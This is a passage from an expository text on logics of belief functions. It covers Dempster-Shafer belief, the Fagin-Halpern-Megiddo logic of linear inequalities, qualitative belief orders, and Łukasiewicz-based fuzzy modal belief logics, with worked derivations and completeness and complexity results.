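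As Pearl quotes him, Shafer was uneasy about "probability of provability" because it suggests that the relation between the evidence and the possible answers is always permanent. For this reason, he held that Dempster's rule does not apply to the prisoners example. Pearl asked for a test that would exclude this case without excluding most practical ones. He imagined a thousand guards, questioned independently, who all name the same prisoner. Their answers would strongly suggest that the prisoner they never name is the victim, yet the calculated belief remains 1/2. Gregory Provan, in *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepted that Pearl's arguments follow from their assumptions, but questioned whether the meaning of a degree of belief must always be independent of the process that produced it.

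## Reasoning with inequalities between beliefs

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, built a two-layer logic whose outer layer has ordinary truth values and uses numerical comparisons as atoms. One version essentially formalises Nils Nilsson's probabilistic logic of 1986. A more general version uses inner measures to cover events that have no assigned probability. Since inner measures and belief functions agree on formulas, this version is a logic of belief functions.

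### The language

The inner layer consists of ordinary propositional formulas. An atom of the outer layer is a linear inequality

a₁·Bel(φ₁) + … + aₙ·Bel(φₙ) ≥ c,

where c and the coefficients are integers. It is true of a mass function if the inequality holds for the beliefs that this mass function determines. The classical connectives then combine atoms into larger formulas.

The restriction to integers barely limits what the logic can express, because one can multiply out any fractions. For example, "the belief in p is at least 0.8" becomes 5·Bel(p) ≥ 4. The formula t < c abbreviates ¬(t ≥ c), and t = c abbreviates the conjunction of t ≥ c and t ≤ c. The formula Bel(p) − 2·Bel(q) ≥ 0 means that p is believed at least twice as much as q.

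This is enough to express a good deal of the theory. Plausibility needs no symbol of its own, since Pl(φ) is 1 − Bel(¬φ). Masses are also sums and differences of beliefs. For example, the mass of {w₁, w₂} is Bel(p) − Bel(p∧q) − Bel(p∧¬q). Even Dempster's rule of conditioning fits, as long as one compares the result with a fixed number. The claim that learning p would raise the belief in q to at least 0.7 becomes, after multiplying out the fraction in the rule,

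10·Bel(p→q) − 3·Bel(¬p) ≥ 7,

together with Bel(¬p) < 1, so that the rule applies. The clerk's evidence satisfies this exactly, with 10 × 0.7 − 0 = 7.

### Three groups of axioms

The first group contains the axioms of classical propositional logic, with modus ponens as the rule of inference. In this group, each inequality is an atom, and its internal structure is not used.

The second group concerns linear inequalities in general. Baldi, Cintula and Noguera (2020), in *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty*, list seven axioms for the probability version, and the belief version uses the same ones. If t is any sum of the kind above, they amount to the following:

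- Bel(φ) ≥ Bel(φ).
- Adding or deleting a term with coefficient 0 makes no difference.
- Neither does changing the order of the terms.
- One may add two inequalities together.
- One may multiply an inequality by a positive integer, or divide by one.
- Either t ≥ c or t ≤ c.
- If t ≥ c, then t > d for every d smaller than c.

Only the third group is about belief:

- Bel(φ) ≥ 0.
- Bel(⊤) = 1 and Bel(⊥) = 0, where ⊤ is a tautology and ⊥ a contradiction.
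- Bel(φ) = Bel(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent.
- Total monotonicity, with one inequality for each number of propositions.

The probability version has a single additivity axiom in place of total monotonicity:

P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) = P(φ).

The observer's beliefs violate additivity. With p for φ and q for ψ, the left-hand side is 0 + 0 and the right-hand side is 0.8. The only other change needed between the two logics' axioms is an explicit statement that a contradiction has belief 0, which would otherwise follow from additivity.

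The scheme replaces one axiom by infinitely many, and no finite part of it implies the rest. The earlier example with three possibilities generalises to any number N. Let the belief be 1 in the whole set, 1/(N−1) in each set that leaves out exactly one possibility, and 0 in every smaller set. This function satisfies the inequalities for fewer than N propositions but violates the one for N propositions, which would require 1 ≥ N/(N−1).

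### A derivation

Suppose someone has taken both reports into account and now believes p to degree at least 0.8 and p→q to degree at least 0.7. The axioms determine how strongly this person must believe that the ferry is cancelled, without any assumption about how the two sources are related.

1. Bel(p∨(p→q)) ≥ Bel(p) + Bel(p→q) − Bel(p∧(p→q)), by monotonicity for two propositions.
2. Bel(p∨(p→q)) = 1, because this disjunction is a tautology.
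3. Bel(p∧(p→q)) = Bel(p∧q), because the two formulas are equivalent.
4. Bel(p∧q) ≥ Bel(p) + Bel(p→q) − 1, from lines 1 to 3.
5. Bel(q) ≥ Bel(p∧q) + Bel(¬p∧q) − Bel(⊥), by monotonicity again, because q is equivalent to (p∧q)∨(¬p∧q).
6. Bel(q) ≥ Bel(p∧q), because Bel(¬p∧q) is at least 0 and Bel(⊥) is 0.
7. Bel(q) ≥ Bel(p) + Bel(p→q) − 1, from lines 4 and 6.

Given the premises 5·Bel(p) ≥ 4 and 10·Bel(p→q) ≥ 7, the inequality axioms turn line 7 into 10·Bel(q) ≥ 5, so the belief in q is at least 0.5.

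No better bound follows from these premises. A mass function with 0.5 on {w₁}, 0.3 on {w₁, w₂} and 0.2 on {w₁, w₃, w₄} gives p a belief of 0.8 and p→q a belief of 0.7, but only {w₁} entails q, so q has a belief of 0.5.

### Completeness by linear algebra

To prove completeness, we show that every formula the axioms cannot refute is true of some mass function. The proof treats the masses as unknowns in a system of linear inequalities. It depends essentially on linear programming, as Baldi and colleagues note of the probability version.

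The axioms must first imply that the unknowns behave like masses. By Shafer's recovery formula, m(E) is a sum of beliefs with alternating signs. If E has k ≥ 2 worlds, it is the union of the k propositions that each leave out one world of E, and the monotonicity inequality for these k propositions rearranges to m(E) ≥ 0. The masses add up to 1 because Bel(⊤) = 1.

Each assignment of truth values to a formula's atoms that makes the formula true gives a finite list of linear inequalities in the masses. Any solution to one of these lists is a mass function that satisfies the formula. If a list has no solution, then by Farkas's lemma, multiplying its inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The inequality axioms allow exactly these steps, so if every list is unsolvable, the axioms refute the formula.

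This argument works only for finitely many premises. Suppose the premises are n·Bel(p) ≥ n − 1 for every positive integer n. Together they imply Bel(p) = 1, but any finite subset of them also allows a value slightly below 1. Since a proof can use only finitely many premises, no proof can derive Bel(p) = 1 from them.

### Small models and NP-completeness

The same linear system also gives a decision procedure, but the number of unknown masses grows from 15 with two propositional variables to more than four billion with five. Fagin and colleagues nevertheless proved that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some mass function makes a given formula true, is NP-complete for belief functions, as it is for probability and classical propositional logic.

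A satisfiable formula that contains r inequalities always has a small model, with at most r + 1 focal sets. Suppose that the formula is true of a mass function m. Any mass function that makes the same inequalities true and the same ones false also satisfies the formula. To find one, we need non-negative masses that add up to 1 and satisfy r inequalities, namely those true of m and the negations of those false of m. By a standard result of linear programming, a solvable system with r + 1 such constraints has a solution in which at most r + 1 of the unknowns, here the masses, are positive.

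Each of these sets might still contain a huge number of worlds, but the formula depends only on which of its k propositions each focal set entails. For each of these propositions that a focal set E does not entail, we choose one world of E where the proposition is false. We then discard the worlds we did not choose. (If E entails all k propositions, we keep any one world.) The smaller set entails the same ones of the k propositions as E. For example, if a formula mentions only the beliefs in p, q and p→q, we can shrink the observer's focal set Ω to {w₂, w₄}. The world w₂ is a counterexample to q and to p→q, and w₄ is a counterexample to p. This changes the belief in ¬q from 0 to 0.2, but the formula does not mention ¬q.

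A model therefore needs at most r + 1 focal sets with at most k worlds each, and its masses can be fractions with reasonably few digits. One can check such a model quickly by evaluating the k propositions in the listed worlds and adding up masses. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers have such short, easily checked certificates. The argument is simpler for probability, because the unknowns are the probabilities of single worlds and there are no focal sets to shrink.

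The problem is also NP-hard, because it includes propositional satisfiability as a special case. A formula φ is satisfiable in classical logic exactly when some mass function makes Bel(φ) ≥ 1 true. If φ holds in a world w, putting all the mass on {w} gives Bel(φ) = 1.

Moving from probability to belief therefore adds infinitely many axioms but does not raise the problem's complexity class. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) uses a similar small-model argument to show that validity is coNP-complete when sources may contradict themselves, which matches the NP-completeness of satisfiability in the earlier logics.

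### Comparisons without numbers

People can often compare two beliefs without being able to put a number on either. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stray dog that both Paula and Quinn claim. It would be odd for someone judging the claims to be 65% confident that the dog is Paula's, but they may well find her evidence more convincing than Quinn's.

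Comparisons are already part of the language above, as inequalities of the form Bel(φ) − Bel(ψ) ≥ 0. If these are the only atoms, we can ask which patterns of comparison are possible under a belief function, without mentioning numbers at all. Wong, Yao and colleagues (1991), in *Axiomatization of qualitative belief structure*, answered this question. Let A ≽ B mean that A is believed at least as much as B, where A and B are sets of worlds. In the version that Dubois and colleagues give, there are four conditions:

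1. Any two propositions are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. If A contains B, then A ≽ B.
3. If A contains B, and C is disjoint from A, then B∪C ≽ A∪C implies B ≽ A.
4. It is not the case that ∅ ≽ Ω.

By the representation theorem, a relation ≽ on the subsets of a finite set satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a belief function Bel such that A ≽ B exactly when Bel(A) ≥ Bel(B).

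Only the third condition needs much explanation, and it is easier to follow in reverse. If A contains B and is believed strictly more than B, then it must still be ahead after we add the same disjoint set C to both. To see that belief functions satisfy this, apply the two-proposition inequality to A and B∪C. Their union is A∪C and their intersection is B, so the inequality becomes

Bel(A∪C) − Bel(B∪C) ≥ Bel(A) − Bel(B).

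If the right-hand side is positive, so is the left. In the storm example, let A be p, B be p∧q and C be ¬p∧q. Someone who believes "the storm hit" more than "the storm hit and the ferry is cancelled" must also believe "the storm hit or the ferry is cancelled" more than "the ferry is cancelled".

The condition also rules out some cautious ways of comparing propositions. In Walley's example of two fair coin tosses with an unknown connection, the lowest possible probability is 1/2 for heads on the first toss and 0 for two heads. Adding the outcome "tails, then heads" to both gives "at least one head" and "heads on the second toss", which both have a lowest probability of 1/2. The strict difference is lost, so no belief function orders the propositions this way.

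The proof uses monotonicity for only two propositions, and the theorem shows that the inequalities for three or more propositions impose no further conditions on the order. For example, the function in the earlier counterexample with a, b and c is not a belief function, but it orders the propositions in the same way as the belief function that puts mass 1/4 on each pair and 1/4 on the whole set. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/4 and 1.

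*Compatibility of Quantitative and Qualitative Representations of Belief* (Wong, Yao and Lingras, 2013) constructs a suitable belief function in its proof. The proof groups equally believed propositions into levels and assigns numbers from the bottom up, starting with 0 for the level of the empty set. Each level gets a larger number than the one before, intended to be large enough to avoid negative masses. Dividing all the numbers by the number for Ω then scales them to the range from 0 to 1.

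The third condition prevents a conflict when a set A and its subset B are believed equally. Every focal set inside A must then also lie inside B. The construction needs positive mass only on sets that are believed more than all their proper subsets. Suppose such a set E lay inside A but not inside B. Then E would be believed more than E∩B. By the third condition, this order would be preserved when the rest of B is added to both sets, so E∪B would be believed more than B. Since A contains E∪B, A would also be believed more than B, which contradicts the assumption that they are believed equally.

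Many belief functions can represent the same order. Suppose that someone believes more strongly that a ferry is cancelled than that it is running, and believes both more than a contradiction and less than a tautology. Wong and colleagues' figures for an order of this form include a probability function, with values 0.6 and 0.4, and a belief function that is not a probability, with values 0.5 and 0.2. The values 0.7 and 0.6 produce the same order, but no belief function can assign them because they add up to more than 1. A person's comparisons can therefore be consistent with belief functions without showing that the person's degrees of belief have that form.

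### Comparative probability

Bruno de Finetti proposed axioms for comparative probability in 1937. His central axiom is stronger than the third condition. It applies to any A and B, whether or not one contains the other. It requires that, for every C disjoint from both, A ≽ B holds if and only if A∪C ≽ B∪C.

Unlike probabilities, belief functions can reverse the order of two events when an event disjoint from both is added to each. Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn is an example. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The natural mass function puts 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, so the belief in red is 1/3 and the belief in black is 0. Adding yellow to both reverses the order, because "red or yellow" still has belief 1/3, while "black or yellow" has belief 2/3.

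De Finetti asked whether his axioms were enough to guarantee a matching probability function. The question stayed open until the 1950s, when Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that they are not. An order on five possibilities can satisfy all the axioms and still contain these four judgements:

- {a, c} above {d}
- {a, d} above {b, c}
- {c, d} above {a, e}
- {b, e} above {a, c, d}

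Each letter occurs equally often on the left and on the right, so the probabilities on each side add up to the same total, although the left-hand total should be larger. To exclude all such cases, we need a condition for lists of comparisons of every length. By contrast, Wong and colleagues prove that every order that satisfies de Finetti's axioms matches some belief function, including the order on a to e.

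When the logic only compares beliefs, belief functions need one condition on three sets, while probability needs an infinite family of conditions. The opposite holds in the logic of inequalities, which uses numbers: probability needs one additivity axiom and belief functions need infinitely many. A belief function has a separate mass for every set of worlds, so it can fit a given order with much more freedom than a probability function, which only gives weights to single worlds.

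### Logics of comparison

In 1994, David Harmanec and Petr Hájek introduced a qualitative belief logic, in which one reasons from statements of the form "φ is believed at least as much as ψ" to others of the same form. Dubois and colleagues call it an example of purely qualitative reasoning about belief functions.

The representation theorem gives a direct axiomatisation of such comparisons, in which each of the four conditions becomes an axiom or a rule about formulas. The second, for instance, becomes the rule that if φ→ψ is a tautology, then ψ is believed at least as much as φ. The completeness proof involves no arithmetic with coefficients. It starts with a consistent set of comparisons in finitely many variables and extends it until it decides every comparison. The resulting order satisfies the four conditions, so the theorem supplies a belief function.

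Bílková and colleagues replace the classical outer layer with an expanded form of Gödel logic, a many-valued logic whose connectives depend only on which of two values is larger. An implication has value 1 when its consequent is at least as true as its antecedent, so an implication between two belief statements compares their degrees of belief. They prove completeness for the comparative versions of belief functions and probability, and for capacities, which only need to give a set at least as high a value as any of its subsets.

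The simplicity of all these systems limits what they can express. They cannot express that p is believed twice as much as q, or that the belief in p exceeds 0.8, and they have no counterpart to the bound of 0.5 in the derivation above.

### Arithmetic in the syntax

The logic of inequalities has the opposite problem. Baldi and colleagues describe its syntax as "rather sophisticated", because each of the infinitely many choices of coefficients and threshold in effect defines a new operator on propositions. Seven of its axioms are not specific to belief and would also hold for quantities such as lengths or prices. In practice, one would probably give a large set of inequalities to a linear programming solver instead of deriving the consequences line by line.

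The logic also takes total monotonicity as an axiom, which doesn't explain why beliefs should satisfy the inequality for large numbers of propositions. If belief in φ is instead read as P(□φ), total monotonicity follows from a simple theorem about knowledge.

I don't think these points count heavily against it as a logic, though they do limit what it can explain.

The formulas of this logic have an obvious meaning, its proof system is complete for finitely many premises, and an algorithm can decide every question in the language. Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella later used the same design for upper probabilities, and Chunlai Zhou adapted it to contradictory information.

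A more serious limit is that linear inequalities cannot express the product of two beliefs. Products are needed to state independence and Dempster's rule, which combines two sources by multiplying their masses. For probability, Fagin and colleagues also studied a language with polynomial inequalities, which can express P(φ∧ψ) = P(φ)·P(ψ). According to Baldi and colleagues, the best known complexity bound for this language is PSPACE, a class that contains NP and may be larger, and the original axiomatisation works only by reduction to the theory of real closed fields, the general algebra of the real numbers.

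In 1995, Hájek, Godo and Esteva proposed another logic for probability. It has a single operator, "φ is probable", and expresses addition and subtraction through the connectives of a many-valued logic.

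## Belief as a degree of truth in Łukasiewicz logic

A vague statement about a quantity, such as "the pressure is high", can be more or less true, depending on the quantity's value. *Fuzzy logic and probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 1995) treats "φ is probable" as a vague statement of this kind, where the quantity is the probability of φ. The formula φ is still simply true or false, but "φ is probable" is true to a degree equal to the probability of φ. If the storm hit with probability 0.8, then "the storm probably hit" is true to degree 0.8.

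Treating the probability of φ as the degree of truth of "φ is probable" is a convention, and it doesn't quite match ordinary speech. Many people would call "the storm probably hit" completely true if the probability were 0.95, and completely false if it were 0.2. The convention is useful because, if the connectives can add and subtract truth values, the laws of probability can be written as formulas. The same idea works for belief functions, with Bel(φ) as the degree of truth of "φ is believed".

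### Connectives that add and subtract

The connectives come from a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz presented in 1930. Its truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and its basic symbols are a constant for 0 and an implication. If A has the value x and B has the value y, then A→B has the value min(1, 1 − x + y). The implication is completely true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, it loses as much truth as B falls short of A. All the other connectives are definable from these two symbols:

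| Connective | Definition | Value | Value if x = 0.8 and y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, A→B | basic | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.9 |
| Negation, ¬A | A→0 | 1 − x | 0.2 |
| Strong disjunction, A⊕B | ¬A→B | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| Strong conjunction, A&B | ¬(¬A⊕¬B) | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.5 |
| Difference, A⊖B | A&¬B | max(0, x − y) | 0.1 |
| Weak disjunction, A∨B | (A→B)→B | max(x, y) | 0.8 |
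| Weak conjunction, A∧B | A&(A→B) | min(x, y) | 0.7 |
| Equivalence, A≡B | (A→B)&(B→A) | 1 minus the difference between x and y | 0.9 |

When x and y are 0 or 1, both conjunctions agree with the classical "and", and both disjunctions agree with the classical "or". They differ only for intermediate values, where ⊕ adds and ⊖ subtracts. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) uses Łukasiewicz logic because this arithmetic allows the axioms for probability and belief to be written as formulas. Gödel logic, the other many-valued logic used for comparing beliefs, can only compare values.

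Some classical laws fail. If A has the value 0.8, then A&A has the value 0.6, so it matters how many times an argument uses a premise. For the same reason, (A→(A→B))→(A→B) is not valid. If A has the value 0.5 and B has the value 0, then A→B has the value 0.5, A→(A→B) has the value 1, and the whole formula has the value 0.5.

### From "probable" to "believed"

In the 1995 system for probability, one axiom makes "¬φ is probable" equivalent to the negation of "φ is probable", and another expresses additivity. Belief functions violate both. Hájek and colleagues listed axiomatising belief functions as an open problem. They suspected that it would need modal operators, because translating the inequalities for belief directly would lead to "very cumbersome axioms".

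The same three researchers did this in *A Fuzzy Modal Logic for Belief Functions* (2001) and in a 2003 journal article. They interpreted belief as the probability that a proposition is known, so their Bφ is short for P□φ. The box comes from the modal logic S5, and the probability operator P works as in the 1995 system. Flaminio, Godo and Marchioni read P□φ as "φ is believable" in *Logics for belief functions on MV-algebras*.

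The six states used earlier to express the coastal observer's beliefs as an inner measure also form a model of this logic. □p is true in exactly the two states where the observer is reliable, so Bp has the value 0.8. No belief depends on how the 0.8 is divided between those two states.

Dubois and colleagues kept this structure but replaced S5 with MEL, the minimal logic whose formulas are Boolean combinations of □φ. They call the result FB(MEL, Ł), where Ł stands for Łukasiewicz logic. Its models are belief functions, or equivalently mass functions, so it does not require states that an agent cannot tell apart.

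The S5 version proves P□φ→Pφ, which means that belief never exceeds probability. The simpler FB(MEL, Ł) cannot express this, because MEL has no unboxed formulas. An extension of MEL allows them and evaluates them on pairs (w, E), where w is the actual world and E is what the agent knows. But a probability logic built on this extension would need probabilities of such pairs, which Dubois and colleagues find hard to interpret in practice. In *A Modal Logic for Uncertainty*, Corsi, Flaminio and colleagues (2023) kept an S5 operator and combined it with Łukasiewicz logic in a more general system that also covers lower probabilities.

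### The logic FB(MEL, Ł)

The language has finitely many propositional variables, and its formulas are either MEL formulas, such as □p or □p∨□¬p, or P-formulas. An atomic P-formula is PΦ, where Φ is a MEL formula, and the Łukasiewicz connectives combine these atoms into larger P-formulas. Bφ abbreviates P□φ. The grammar excludes nested expressions such as P(Pp→Pq) and mixtures such as p & Pq. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* defends this kind of restriction, arguing that truth values are hard to justify for formulas that apply the same measure both to a plain proposition and to a statement about the measure.

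A mass function m determines the truth value of every P-formula in two steps:

- The value of PΦ is the sum of m(E) over all the sets E on which Φ is true.
- The Łukasiewicz truth functions then give the values of compound formulas.

In particular, the value of Bφ is Bel(φ).

The language can also express probabilities of more complicated states of knowledge. The probability that the observer's evidence settles whether the storm hit, P(□p∨□¬p), is 0.8. The probability that the evidence leaves the question of the ferry open, P(◇q∧◇¬q), is 1. This second probability equals the plausibility of q minus the belief in q, so one can also write it without P as ¬B¬q ⊖ Bq.

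A P-formula A follows from a set of premises if A has the value 1 under every belief function that gives all the premises the value 1. Intermediate truth values are used in calculating the value of a formula, but consequence depends only on whether formulas have the value 1.

The proof system combines the axioms and rules of MEL, for the inner formulas, with those of Łukasiewicz logic, for the outer ones. Four axioms connect them:

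- FP0: PΦ, whenever Φ is a theorem of MEL
- FP1: P(Φ→Ψ) → (PΦ→PΨ)
- FP2: P(¬Φ) ≡ ¬PΦ
- FP3: P(Φ∨Ψ) ≡ (PΦ→P(Φ∧Ψ)) → PΨ

The connectives inside P are classical and those outside it belong to Łukasiewicz logic, even where the symbols look the same. In FP1, for example, the first arrow is classical and the other two are Łukasiewicz implications. The axiom means that P(Φ→Ψ) is at most 1 − P(Φ) + P(Ψ). This holds because Φ→Ψ fails exactly when Φ is true and Ψ is false, and the probability of that is at least P(Φ) − P(Ψ).

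FP3 is additivity, though one would hardly guess it from the formula. Dubois and colleagues admit that it "might look a bit mysterious" and give an equivalent version:

P(Φ∨Ψ) ≡ PΦ ⊕ (PΨ ⊖ P(Φ∧Ψ)).

Both versions of the axiom give the correct value in an example where Φ is □p, Ψ is □(p→q), and the mass function puts 0.5 on {w₁}, 0.3 on {w₁, w₂} and 0.2 on {w₁, w₃, w₄}. The first two sets make Φ true, so PΦ is 0.8. The first and third make Ψ true, so PΨ is 0.7. Only {w₁} makes both true, so P(Φ∧Ψ) is 0.5. Every set makes at least one true, so P(Φ∨Ψ) is 1. In the original axiom, 0.8→0.5 has the value 0.7, and 0.7→0.7 has the value 1, which matches P(Φ∨Ψ). The second version gives 0.8 ⊕ (0.7 ⊖ 0.5) = 0.8 ⊕ 0.2 = 1.

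The subtraction has to come first. If we added 0.8 and 0.7 first, the sum would be cut off at 1, and subtracting 0.5 would leave 0.5 instead of 1. With the subtraction first, the limits at 0 and 1 never change the result. P(Φ∧Ψ) is at most PΨ, so the difference is not negative, and the final sum is the probability of Φ∨Ψ, so it cannot exceed 1.

The additivity axiom applies to disjunctions of MEL formulas, not to disjunctions inside a box. For the observer, it correctly gives □p∨□¬p the probability 0.8 ⊕ (0 ⊖ 0) = 0.8, while B(p∨¬p) has the value 1. Since □φ∨□ψ implies □(φ∨ψ) in MEL, the axioms only yield an implication for belief:

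Bφ ⊕ (Bψ ⊖ B(φ∧ψ)) → B(φ∨ψ).

This is total monotonicity for two propositions. The versions for three or more propositions are also theorems, so none of them has to be an axiom.

### What the formulas express

The implication Bψ→Bφ compares two beliefs. It is completely true exactly when Bel(ψ) ≤ Bel(φ), that is, when φ is believed at least as much as ψ. (One sentence by Dubois and colleagues states the reverse, but their truth function and the laws they derive require this direction.) Otherwise, its truth value is 1 minus the amount by which Bel(ψ) exceeds Bel(φ). If p has belief 0.8 and q has belief 0.5, then Bp→Bq has the value 0.7. In the logic of inequalities, the same comparison would be false.

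The graded version of a law can therefore be stronger than the qualitative one. One of the four conditions on comparisons under belief functions concerns a proposition ψ, a stronger proposition φ, and a third proposition χ that is incompatible with ψ. Dubois and colleagues state it as a rule, from B(ψ∨χ)→B(φ∨χ) to Bψ→Bφ. Monotonicity for two propositions in fact makes the whole implication valid:

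(B(ψ∨χ)→B(φ∨χ)) → (Bψ→Bφ).

It means that adding χ to both sides never reduces the lead of ψ over φ. The rule only prevents the lead from disappearing.

The two conjunctions also have a clear use. These two formulas are valid:

- Bφ & Bψ → B(φ∧ψ)
- B(φ∧ψ) → Bφ ∧ Bψ

The strong conjunction of two beliefs is thus a lower bound for the belief in the conjunction, and the weak conjunction is an upper bound. If p and q both have belief 0.5, these bounds are 0 and 0.5. The two mass functions used earlier to show that belief is not truth-functional for conjunction reach one bound each.

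Strong disjunction makes it possible to express multiples. Bψ⊕Bψ → Bφ is completely true exactly when

Bel(φ) ≥ min(2·Bel(ψ), 1),

so it means that φ is believed at least twice as much as ψ, up to the cap at 1. The cap matters when Bel(ψ) is more than 0.5. If Bel(ψ) is 0.6 and Bel(φ) is 1, the formula is completely true, although 1 is less than twice 0.6. One can exclude such cases by adding the condition Bψ→¬Bψ, which is completely true only if Bel(ψ) is at most 0.5.

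### Adding numbers to the language

The same technique can express some numerical thresholds. ¬Bφ→Bφ is completely true exactly when the belief in φ is at least 0.5. The threshold 0.6 takes more work:

¬Bφ⊕¬Bφ → Bφ⊕(Bφ&Bφ).

If Bel(φ) is 0.6, both sides have the value 0.8. The left side is larger when Bel(φ) is below 0.6 and smaller when it is above 0.6. Such formulas exist for every rational threshold because Łukasiewicz formulas can express any linear function with integer coefficients, cut off at 0 and 1. Robert McNaughton proved this, and Baldi and colleagues use his theorem for probability. But these formulas are an awkward and hard-to-read way to write "the belief in φ is at least 0.6".

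A more practical solution is Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant to Łukasiewicz logic for every rational number from 0 to 1. Jan Pavelka introduced this kind of logic in 1979, and Hájek later simplified it. If we write each constant as the number itself, the formula 0.6 has the value 0.6 in every model. Statements about numerical degrees of belief then become short:

| Formula | Completely true exactly when |
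|---|---|
| 0.6 → Bφ | Bel(φ) is at least 0.6 |
| Bφ → 0.6 | Bel(φ) is at most 0.6 |
| 0.6 ≡ Bφ | Bel(φ) is exactly 0.6 |
| 0.6 → ¬B¬φ | Pl(φ) is at least 0.6 |

The proof system also needs "bookkeeping" axioms to calculate with the constants. For any rational r and s, they make r→s equivalent to the constant for min(1, 1 − r + s). For example, 0.8→0.7 is equivalent to 0.9. One can derive the corresponding rule for strong conjunction, which makes r&s equivalent to the constant for max(r + s − 1, 0). Dubois and colleagues call the resulting belief logic FB(MEL, RPL).

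The constants help with reasoning from partly believed premises. The observer's report does not make Bp completely true, so Bp cannot be used as a premise, but 0.8→Bp can. The 1995 system did the same with graded formulas, pairs (A, r) that mean "A is true at least to degree r".

Hájek and colleagues noticed that their system had no obvious way to express strict bounds, such as a probability above 0.6. Matthias Baaz's connective △ solves this problem. △A has the value 1 if A is completely true and 0 otherwise, so ¬△(Bφ→0.6) means that the belief in φ is greater than 0.6. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) adds △ and truth constants to the 1995 logic of probability.

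### Graded modus ponens

Suppose that φ is believed to degree r or more, and φ→ψ to degree s or more. FB(MEL, RPL) proves that ψ is believed at least to degree max(r + s − 1, 0). In symbols, the step is from

r → Bφ and s → B(φ→ψ) to max(r + s − 1, 0) → Bψ.

Dubois and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ) is axiom K of MEL.
2. P(□(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ)), by FP0.
3. B(φ→ψ) → P(□φ→□ψ), by FP1 and line 2.
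4. P(□φ→□ψ) → (Bφ→Bψ), by FP1 again.
5. B(φ→ψ) → (Bφ→Bψ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. (Bφ & B(φ→ψ)) → Bψ, because A→(C→D) and (A&C)→D are equivalent in Łukasiewicz logic.
7. (r & s) → (Bφ & B(φ→ψ)), from the two premises.
8. (r & s) → Bψ, from lines 6 and 7.

The bookkeeping axioms then replace r & s by max(r + s − 1, 0).

In the storm example, the premises are 0.8→Bp and 0.7→B(p→q). Since 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, the conclusion is 0.5→Bq, so the belief that the ferry is cancelled is at least 0.5. The logic of inequalities gives the same bound, which is the best possible.

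The rule adds up the doubts about p and p→q. The probability that p is not known is at most 0.2, and the probability that p→q is not known is at most 0.3. The probability that at least one is not known is therefore at most 0.5, whatever the relation between the observer and the clerk. q is known whenever both are, so its probability of being known is at least 0.5.

Doubts add up quickly in a longer argument. If we also believe to degree 0.9 that a cancelled ferry means late post, our belief that the post is late is at least 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4. If a conclusion needs ten premises, each believed to degree 0.9, the lower bound on our belief in it is 0.

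Repeated use of this rule does not always give the best bound. Suppose that three unrelated statements a, b and c are each believed to degree at least 2/3, and let ψ be "at least two of the three are true". Any two of the statements entail ψ, so graded modus ponens gives a bound of 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Using the third statement as well only lowers the result. But the three beliefs add up to at least 2, so focal sets must on average entail two of the statements. If x is the mass of the focal sets that entail two or three of them, then

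3x + (1 − x) ≥ 2,

and x is at least 1/2. The belief in ψ is therefore at least 1/2. This is the best possible bound, since we can put mass 1/2 on the worlds where all three statements are true and 1/6 on each of Mod(a), Mod(b) and Mod(c).

In principle, FB(MEL, RPL) can derive optimal lower bounds in general, although Dubois and colleagues write that it is "far from obvious" whether it can. Their completeness theorem for finitely many premises implies this result. The best bound is the solution of a linear programming problem with rational coefficients, so it is a rational number t, and t→Bψ is completely true in every model of the premises. By the theorem, t→Bψ is therefore provable from the premises. Finding a proof remains difficult, and graded modus ponens alone is not enough.

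### Does this confuse belief with truth?

Critics have long complained that many-valued logics of uncertainty treat degrees of belief as degrees of truth. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes much of the controversy about fuzzy logic in artificial intelligence to this "unfortunate confusion". A logic in which "φ is believed" has the truth value Bel(φ) might seem to make the same mistake.

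Hájek and colleagues anticipated the objection and agreed with its premise. They reject the idea that fuzzy logic is a "poor man's probability theory", because degrees of truth can be truth-functional and probabilities cannot. In a truth-functional logic, the probability of a formula cannot be the degree of truth of that same formula, although Giangiacomo Gerla had built a fuzzy system without truth functions in which it is. But they hold that the probability can be the degree of truth of a different formula, one meaning that the first is probable.

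The two layers of the belief logic follow the same principle, since Bp can have an intermediate value but p cannot. They also distinguish B(p→q) from Bp→Bq, which a careless formalisation would merge. B(p→q) is about the evidence for a conditional, while Bp→Bq compares the evidence for two propositions. The clerk's evidence gives B(p→q) the value 0.7 but Bp→Bq the value 1, because p and q both have belief 0. On the observer's evidence, the values are 0 and 0.2. Line 5 of the derivation above ensures that the value of B(p→q) never exceeds that of Bp→Bq, but the two values can differ.

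I find this reply convincing. Dubois and Prade, two of the most persistent critics of the confusion, seem to have accepted it too, since they helped develop FB(MEL, Ł). The reply leaves open whether "φ is believed" is a vague statement whose truth comes in degrees. Someone might hold that there are only facts about how strongly the evidence supports φ, and that "Bp is 0.8 true" is a roundabout way of stating such a fact.

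A reader who distrusts degrees of truth can treat the intermediate values as a compact notation for arithmetic. The logic's consequence relation depends only on which formulas are completely true, and whether a formula is completely true depends on which linear inequalities the beliefs satisfy. For probability, Baldi and colleagues translate in both directions between the two-valued logic of linear inequalities and the Łukasiewicz version with △, preserving which conclusions follow from which premises. They describe the Łukasiewicz version as shifting complexity from the syntax of the atomic statements to the semantics of the connectives.

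## Proof systems, completeness and complexity

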